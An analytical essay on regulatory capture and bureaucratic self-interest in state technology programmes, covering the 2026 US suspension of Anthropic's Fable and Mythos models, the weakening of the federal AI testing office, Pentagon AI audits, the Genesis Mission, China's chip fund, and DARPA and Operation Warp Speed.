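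On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went on general sale. Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

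Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials, who suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

On Friday morning Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, and other senior officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials then held three tense calls with Amodei and urged him to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than one that removed all the safeguards. The officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and believed they had proof of a danger.

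The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Just after five o'clock that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

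### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. It names Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, and describes Lutnick's role as smaller.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about the decision. He admitted that no other department had reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally have a say. But Commerce can also tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, and Kessler said such a letter didn't require the other departments' formal agreement. He said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call.

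When asked who had made that assessment, Kessler pointed to the department's testing office, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the time. Transformer found that the office had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that the office's head had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But it also found that the office's tests seemed to have had little influence on the outcome.

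The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

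### Amazon's warning

Amazon's part in the affair only partly resembles the capture that public choice theory predicts. Amazon develops its own AI models, and a warning from Jassy, its chief executive, led to the withdrawal of a competitor's best product. But Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud business. Even if the stake were worth only what Amazon paid, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $1.3 billion. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the problem before Jassy spoke to Bessent, and Jassy's warning covered every leading developer.

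Accounts differ on how Jassy came to raise the matter. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up during a call about something else, while a source told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked Amazon for its opinion. Amazon did not ask for export controls in either version. The company said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details. On this evidence, Amazon prompted the decision but probably did not choose it.

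### Security or hostility

Officials had good reason to be concerned. Anthropic itself had described models of this kind as dangerous in the wrong hands, and the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Bessent was in charge of the response because an attack could threaten banks. After Jassy's warning, he would have had to explain himself if a criminal used Fable to rob a bank, so fear of blame may have made him act faster than the danger required.

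Other facts fit the security explanation less well. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report, yet the government left those models on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that officials never mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

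The order also matched the danger poorly because it covered only foreigners. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. But officials had first asked the company to fix or withdraw the model, and may have turned to export law because they had no better option. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private orders to individual companies.

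Hostility to Anthropic, unrelated to how dangerous Fable was, probably also played a part. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports an official's complaint that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance and now felt betrayed. Officials also resented Anthropic's use of a security expert they considered a radical Democrat. One person familiar with their thinking said a change of attitude by the company might be enough to settle the matter.

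Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser but still advised the president, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. The White House had led the effort to repair relations after the dispute, which suggests that punishing the company was not its only aim.

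The export control bureau extended its own power, as we might expect of an agency seeking growth, and was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But it was the White House and the Treasury that pushed for the order. The bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, so it does not seem to have been looking for more work.

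### The terms of release

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to general sale the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and lend the government staff and computing power for testing and research.

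These terms support the security explanation. A politician who threatened a company to extract favours would want donations, jobs or praise, and the published terms include none of these. But the order, though it began as a show of force, could make capture more likely later, because a testing office that relies on a developer's staff and computers will find it harder to criticise that developer.

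Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. His letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. An official could therefore threaten to reimpose them for reasons unrelated to security, and outsiders would struggle to notice. This possibility has not silenced Anthropic so far, as Amodei spent the autumn campaigning for stricter federal rules.

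### OpenAI's delay

On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become permanent. After more tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, it put the model on general sale on 9 July.

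| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government intervened | An order backed by penalties | A request |
| When it intervened | Three days after general release | Before general release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

The delay to GPT-5.6 counts against the idea that officials wanted to help OpenAI. Fable was off the market when GPT-5.6 was ready, so an administration that favoured OpenAI would have let it sell the model at once. The government delayed the model even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat next to Trump at an international summit nine days earlier. Restrictions on both companies also threatened the whole industry's foreign sales, according to Axios' *Export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*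 (2026). We would not expect such restrictions if AI developers as a group had captured the government.

Still, the government gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI. Officials may have favored a friendlier company, or they may have learned from the earlier confusion to step in before a launch. They may also have wanted to dispel the suspicion that they had singled out Anthropic. Three weeks of events are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

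The White House denied that OpenAI had needed permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". This is true under the June executive order, but Kessler told Congress a week later that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. A developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best product within hours would hesitate to decline such a request.

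### An adviser with investments in AI

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his investments have raised the question of whether he advised the president in his own interest. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House gave him ethics waivers that allowed him to work on AI policy while he sold some holdings and kept others. Public filings did not show what the remaining stakes were worth or when he had sold the rest.

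Sacks dismissed the article and said he had refuted its accusations in detail before the newspaper published it. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that federal ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that his government work had cost him money.

Sacks's opposition to state AI laws suited an investor in AI. But many people without such investments also oppose these laws, and Sacks had made his career in technology companies long before he joined the government. Like the regulators at OTS, he may sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the country.

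Sacks's investments don't easily explain his conduct on the export controls. He publicly defended an order that alarmed investors and took a popular model away from the many companies that build products on it. A stake in one of Anthropic's direct rivals might have gained value from the order, but most AI investments would have lost value. However, Transformer reports that a White House economic official later pushed for terms friendlier to industry, in line with Sacks's views.

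By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks's holdings establish only a possible motive. To establish more than that, an investigator would need dated records of his trades and of his advice on particular decisions. A simpler remedy would be to make advisers sell all their AI investments before they start work. This might deter some knowledgeable people, but a president can ask for an investor's opinion without giving him an official post.

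### The office that was supposed to know

The government's testing office began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and nobody has to act on its findings.

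In April 2026 the White House removed the office's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer says people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The White House may instead have worried that a former employee would favor Anthropic or be too hard on its rivals. But the office's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work for OpenAI and kept his post, so a past job with a leading developer was evidently not disqualifying in itself.

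In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the office's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the director of the parent institute has been running the office as well.

The order to stop publishing makes the dispute over Fable harder to judge. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards on a model that the government had just forced off the market. But Anthropic benefits from this account, and the order prevents the researchers from publishing their own.

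The office also has only about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan of $10 million. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. A draft bill would authorise $100 million, but House budget rules have limited a smaller bill to $20 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a properly equipped centre would need at least $155 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year.

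Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and also lacks legal power over developers.

| | US testing office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Weaknesses credited to it in the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos | None | Several |
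| Link to the head of government | Staff answer informally to a White House office | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |

The comparison with Britain shows that a government can pay for a capable testing office if it wants one, even without a law to regulate developers. It is less clear that the British office is more independent than the American one. One of its interim directors came from the country's signals intelligence agency, and its senior staff advise the prime minister, which could expose it to political pressure. But Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect, which may make it easier for its officials to report bad news.

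### Closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help manage the office six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said the office's staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

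Critics fear that political appointees will now soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think the office will gain influence and perhaps funding. Its small part in the decision about Fable lends some support to the second view, because an independent office protects the public very little if it is ignored. But the office no longer publishes its findings, so the public would struggle to tell whether officials had changed one.

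The leading developers' public conduct doesn't support the suspicion of corrosive capture, although a weak and silent testing office would suit a developer with something to hide. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the office more money and backing, and Anthropic offered it staff and computing power. They may prefer a friendly tester without legal powers to a real regulator, but that would give them a reason to want the office funded. Security could explain why the office withholds details that might help attackers, though it could still publish summaries.

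Political leaders' desire for control explains more of the record. It fits the removal of a director from a company they disliked, the end of independent publication, and the transfer of senior staff to the White House. Poor coordination may partly explain the transfer, but not why the office had to stop publishing.

The theory that agencies try to maximize their budgets fits the office's history poorly. Its budget is tiny, even though the office knows more about frontier models than almost anyone else in government and public alarm about AI should have made more funding easy to justify. One reason is that an agency needs someone to argue for it, and the office had no permanent head for most of 2026. Another is that its superiors could remove anyone who argued for it too effectively.

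Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model comes closer to fitting this case, since the office is small and its senior staff are moving nearer to the centre of power. But the White House arranged this, rather than the officials themselves as in Dunleavy's model.

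## Audits and prosecutions: how states have run technology programmes

The American office that tests frontier models is too small to waste much money. Other public technology programmes spend billions, and auditors and courts have documented at length how the money was spent. Some of these programmes build or buy technology, and others make the state a shareholder in the companies that supply it.

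### A Pentagon that does not know all its own projects

AI was one of four technologies that each received more than $1 billion in US defence funding in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Pentagon's technology office is supposed to oversee how the Army, Navy and Air Force spend such money. *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, reports an official's estimate that the technology office's data covered only 70% to 80% of the services' technology projects.

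The office's staff also told the auditors that they could not stop the services from duplicating one another's work. For example, members of Congress wanted the services to combine their efforts to find back-ups for satellite navigation, but the office had no power to order this and could only try to persuade the services. Air Force officials blamed the office, saying it receives more data than it has the resources to analyse.

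GAO suggested that Congress let the office certify the services' research budgets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, the services replied that this would restrict their autonomy "to an unacceptable degree", while the office supported it. Each side argued for its own power, as the models of official self-interest predict, but the auditors, who had nothing to gain, agreed with the office.

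AI projects have been especially hard to count. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon's first inventory of them left out classified work, and that nobody had clearly defined which part of the department was responsible for what. The Pentagon has since carried out six of the seven recommendations. In August 2026 it was still working on the last, a document defining those responsibilities, and expected to finish it by April 2027.

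In one of the six recommendations, GAO had asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon later dropped the platform and adopted other tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. This may well have been the right decision, but a count of closed recommendations would not show that the platform had been dropped.

Part of the delay over responsibilities came from a 2025 reorganisation that put the Pentagon's AI office under its technology chief. Some analysts feared the move would sideline the AI work. A senior official in the AI office, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), says the change has let the office move much more quickly.

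### Buying from people who know more than you do

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI by four federal agencies. It found buyers who lacked the expertise to bargain well, but no bribery or favouritism. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing between suppliers. The federal disaster agency bought a system for assessing damage, but could not share the results with state governments because it had not obtained the rights to the data. In another case, the agency was short of time and used an existing contract, which did not let it require the supplier to test the system after the sale.

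Suppliers sometimes started the process themselves. One agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. An unrequested chatbot does little harm, but the same weakness would be serious if an agency buying a frontier model let the developer decide which safety tests to run.

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, so the next buyer could easily repeat the same mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already recommended that the Pentagon write department-wide guidance on buying AI. By May 2025 the Pentagon had only partly done so, and the three services were waiting for that guidance before writing their own.

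The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was one of four similar agreements with leading AI companies, made under an authority that exempts the deals from most normal purchasing rules. GAO has found that such agreements are more flexible but risk reducing accountability. Still, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, having four suppliers protected it from depending on any one of them.

The Pentagon's record with weapons is worse than its record with AI so far. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concludes that the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes have wasted billions of dollars since 1990, often without delivering anything soldiers could use. The department has never passed a full audit of its accounts. It has a new plan to pass one by the end of 2028, but GAO still has questions about how the plan will work.

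### The Genesis Mission after one year

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the largest American attempt to organise AI research through the state. President Trump created it in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science within ten years. It gives researchers computing power, scientific data and AI models, many of which come from private companies, so it is not an attempt to build a frontier model in a government laboratory.

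According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the mission had started 297 research projects at 369 institutions by its first anniversary. It had also brought a supercomputer called Lux into operation in less than a year. The department's partners are the chipmaker AMD on Lux, and Oracle and Nvidia on two more machines (Department of Energy (2026)).

After a merit review, companies led only 19 of the first 278 projects, while universities led 168 and national laboratories 87, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). That selection does not look like a favour to industry. These are the department's own figures, however, and they do not measure results. The department announced the projects only in July 2026, so an auditor could not yet say whether they had made anyone more productive.

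The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office (Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis across three offices. Niskanen would have expected Gil's request, and perhaps also the complaint that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis, which Gil disputes (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Contrary to Niskanen's model, however, Congress did not accept a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

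Private partners have promised $2.5 billion, more than five times the amount in the Senate draft, mostly as computing power and access to models. The value of such donations is hard to check. If a company donates computing with a list price of $100 million that costs $40 million to supply, it has given $40 million and gained thousands of scientists who know how to use its products. The scientists may still be much better off, but the department, like the testing office, may become reluctant to criticise its donors.

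The Energy Department's supervision of its laboratories is also in dispute. In August 2026 the department revised 46 of the directives that govern them and cancelled four. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), legislators asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the contractors who run the laboratories had drafted any of the new wording. The department says the changes replace paperwork with accountability for performance. Many Genesis projects take place in the same laboratories, though the letter does not concern Genesis.

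### China's chip fund and the men who ran it

In 2014, China set up a national fund to invest in semiconductors. It raised about $22 billion at first, another $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. The fund buys shares in chip companies alongside local governments and private investors. Its managers therefore had great power over which companies grew, and outsiders could see little of how they used that power.

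In the summer of 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into Ding Wenwu, who headed the fund, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. Several of their colleagues came under investigation too. The authorities also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group that had borrowed heavily and defaulted on its debts. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence, which usually becomes life imprisonment. The court found he had taken state assets worth 470 million yuan (about $65 million) and cost the state another 890 million yuan by steering profits to people close to him.

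The most notorious failure was a local project that did not involve the national fund. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, known as HSMC, started in 2017, promising to invest nearly $20 billion in advanced chips. A district government in Wuhan held a tenth of the shares and supplied much of the money, while the private owners of the rest reportedly put in nothing. HSMC hired a famous engineer from Taiwan as its chief executive and bought an advanced machine for printing chips, then pledged the unused machine as security for a bank loan. The district took the company over in 2020 and closed it the next year, before it had produced any chips.

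Despite this, the national fund has had successes. It helped to finance Yangtze Memory, which in 2022 was among the first companies in the world to sell memory chips with more than 200 layers. It also holds shares in SMIC, which in 2023 made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone even though it could not buy the best equipment because of American export controls. But China still fell well short of its target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025.

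Yangtze Memory, one of the fund's greatest successes, began as part of Zhao's Tsinghua Unigroup, which was also the source of the fund's worst proven corruption. Zhao's crimes cost the state 1.36 billion yuan, about 1% of the 139 billion that the fund first raised. HSMC alone reportedly absorbed about 15 billion yuan, more than ten times as much. In a state AI project, officials who believe an impressive salesman may cost the state more than officials who steal.

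### When the licensing department owns shares

The US Commerce Department both promotes exports and decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, lists $590 million for the part of the department that helps companies export and $414 million for the bureau that restricts exports. Two arrangements made in August 2025 added a financial interest to this older conflict.

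The first concerned chip sales to China. The government had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there in April, but then agreed to license the sales if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue. It made the same deal with AMD. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

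Suppose a sale of chips worth $8 billion would earn Nvidia's shareholders $4 billion and do $5 billion of expected harm to national security. The country would lose $1 billion, so officials should refuse the licence. Taking 25% of the revenue would bring the Treasury $2 billion, but if Nvidia pays this out of its profit, the money only moves from shareholders to taxpayers and the country still loses $1 billion. An official who adds the Treasury's $2 billion to the original $4 billion profit will see a gain of $1 billion and approve the sale. The calculation changes only if Nvidia can make its Chinese customers pay more.

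Officials may make this mistake sincerely, because the revenue appears in the budget at once, while the harm may take years to appear and may be impossible to trace. Budget maximization explains little here, because the money does not go to the bureau that issues the licences. The political leaders who announce the revenue have more to gain from it.

The second arrangement made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders. It received 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already set aside as grants for Intel's factories. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his business ties to China. He dropped the demand after the two men had met and the deal was under way. The Commerce Department holds the shares, so it now gains when Intel does well, but it also decides on export licences for Intel's competitors. The House Science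 Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing office, also took control of $7.4 billion in chip research funds after the department ended a contract with an outside body.

The government has a reasonable case for both arrangements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get something for money the previous administration was giving away, and by the end of 2025 Intel's shares had risen far above the government's purchase price. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most questions. Intel is the only American company that might compete with Taiwan in making the most advanced chips, so its survival matters for defence. Officials argued that selling older chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The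 January rules limited the quantity and required an independent laboratory to test the chips.

None of these arguments requires the licensing department to hold the stake. The Treasury could own the shares and collect the money, while a separate body decided on licences without knowing what each licence was worth to the budget.

### Two programmes that delivered

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded risky military research since 1958. It paid for the network that became the internet, developed the first stealth aircraft and gave Moderna early funding for messenger RNA vaccines. It has about 100 programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. Each has a specific technical goal, hires competing teams from universities and companies, and can drop those that fall behind. A manager who will soon leave has little reason to expand her budget and staff, though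 she may have a reason to please a future employer.

DARPA also had a large failure in AI. From 1983 it spent about $1 billion over ten years trying to create machine intelligence. The initiative produced useful computers and software but fell far short of its goal, and the agency moved on to other work. Stopping was a strength, since the officials Niskanen describes would have sought more money to continue.

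Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, began in May 2020 and aimed to have the first of 300 million doses ready by January 2021. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies and ordered 800 million doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The surplus was insurance against failure, though an auditor might call the order far too large for 330 million people. If each vaccine had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all six failing would have been less than 2%.

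Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, faster than almost any expert had thought possible. Pfizer had accepted an advance order but no development money, so the programme deserves only part of the credit for that vaccine. Deliveries were slower than planned, with about 64 million doses released by the end of January. The contractor Emergent BioSolutions contaminated vaccine at its Baltimore factory, and hundreds of millions of doses went to waste. The programme's scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, kept shares in his former employer, GlaxoSmithKline, while the government paid for a vaccine the company was developing. His shares could not change the results of a clinical trial, and the vaccine fell behind its rivals.

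Both programmes had fixed goals, temporary leaders and competing suppliers. HSMC had a grand aim and no competitor, and nobody checked its progress until the money was gone. A permanent institution can also work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* points to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a university manages for the space agency NASA and which has landed several rovers on Mars. It cites experts who think such laboratories do best when the government sets the objectives and lets the laboratory choose the methods. It also notes complaints that agencies renew these laboratories' contracts without seriously considering alternatives, and that the laboratories' missions tend to expand.

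A fixed goal is much harder to define for AI safety than for a vaccine. Warp Speed's managers could not declare success themselves, because the vaccines had to pass trials with tens of thousands of volunteers and review by a separate regulator. A state laboratory with a deadline for building advanced AI would have every feature that made these programmes fast, but no comparable way to establish when the result was safe.

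### How the predictions hold up

| Programme | Oversized output | Waste | Favours to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI | Nobody has measured the right amount | Some duplicated research and an abandoned platform | Suppliers influence some purchases, with no proof of favouritism |
| Genesis Mission | The director wants more money, but Congress has resisted | Too early to judge | Partners gain users, but companies lead few projects |
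| China's chip investments | American officials allege too many factories for older chips | HSMC and other failed local projects | Proved in court at Tsinghua Unigroup |
| Operation Warp Speed | A deliberate surplus of doses | Contaminated vaccine | A conflict of interest with no known effect |
| DARPA | Little sign of it | Failed projects, which it expects | Competition limits them |

Waste is the best supported of the three predictions, which fits Niskanen's later theory better than his first. But in most of these cases the waste came from ignorance or poor coordination, and there is little sign that officials benefited from the money. Oversized output has the weakest support, though the Army provided a small example of the desire for bigger budgets behind that prediction. Its officials first understood that one Pentagon fund for prototypes would come on top of their usual budget, and called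 it "free money". They later learned that the Pentagon would cut their other research to pay for it.

These American audits found no corruption on Zhao's scale, but auditors reviewing contracts are less likely to find such corruption than police with access to bank statements. The arrangements with Nvidia and Intel fit a different prediction, that political leaders will use the state's power over companies to extract something from them.

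### Why nobody knows how often such programmes fail

Counting audit findings does not show how often government programmes fail. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 610 unresolved suggestions for reducing duplication and saving money across the federal government, but one programme may receive ten suggestions and another none. GAO also mostly looks where Congress asks it to, usually because somebody already suspects a problem. It warns that the 13 AI purchases it reviewed do not represent federal purchases in general.

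Prosecutions are an even worse guide. In China, the Communist Party chooses whom to investigate, and it announced the chip cases when its leaders were reportedly angry about slow progress. Corruption in a successful programme may have attracted less attention. Success stories have the opposite bias, since people write books about the internet and forget the projects DARPA dropped.

Calculating a failure rate also requires a complete list of programmes, which the federal government does not have. Government Executive (2026) reports that GAO's recommendation for a full inventory with funding and performance information remains unimplemented. Agencies had fully or partly addressed 77% of GAO's recommendations on duplication, but this measures how they respond to criticism rather than how often their programmes fail.

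The Pentagon's technology office publishes something like a success rate. In its 2023 figures, 42 of the 50 prototypes moved on to a regular military programme. But the office defines success itself, and a prototype can count as a success by joining a programme that soldiers never use. The Pentagon proposed to cancel one of the three funds behind these prototypes because it was no longer a priority, despite the fund's 83% success rate.

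Missing projects add to the uncertainty. If the office knows about 75 of every 100 projects and 60 of those succeed, its observed success rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60%, if all the hidden projects fail, to 85%, if they all succeed. Secret AI projects are the most likely to be missing. A government could narrow the range by recording every programme's goal, budget and deadline on the day it starts, as medical researchers do when they register trials, and by letting a few cleared auditors see the secret entries.
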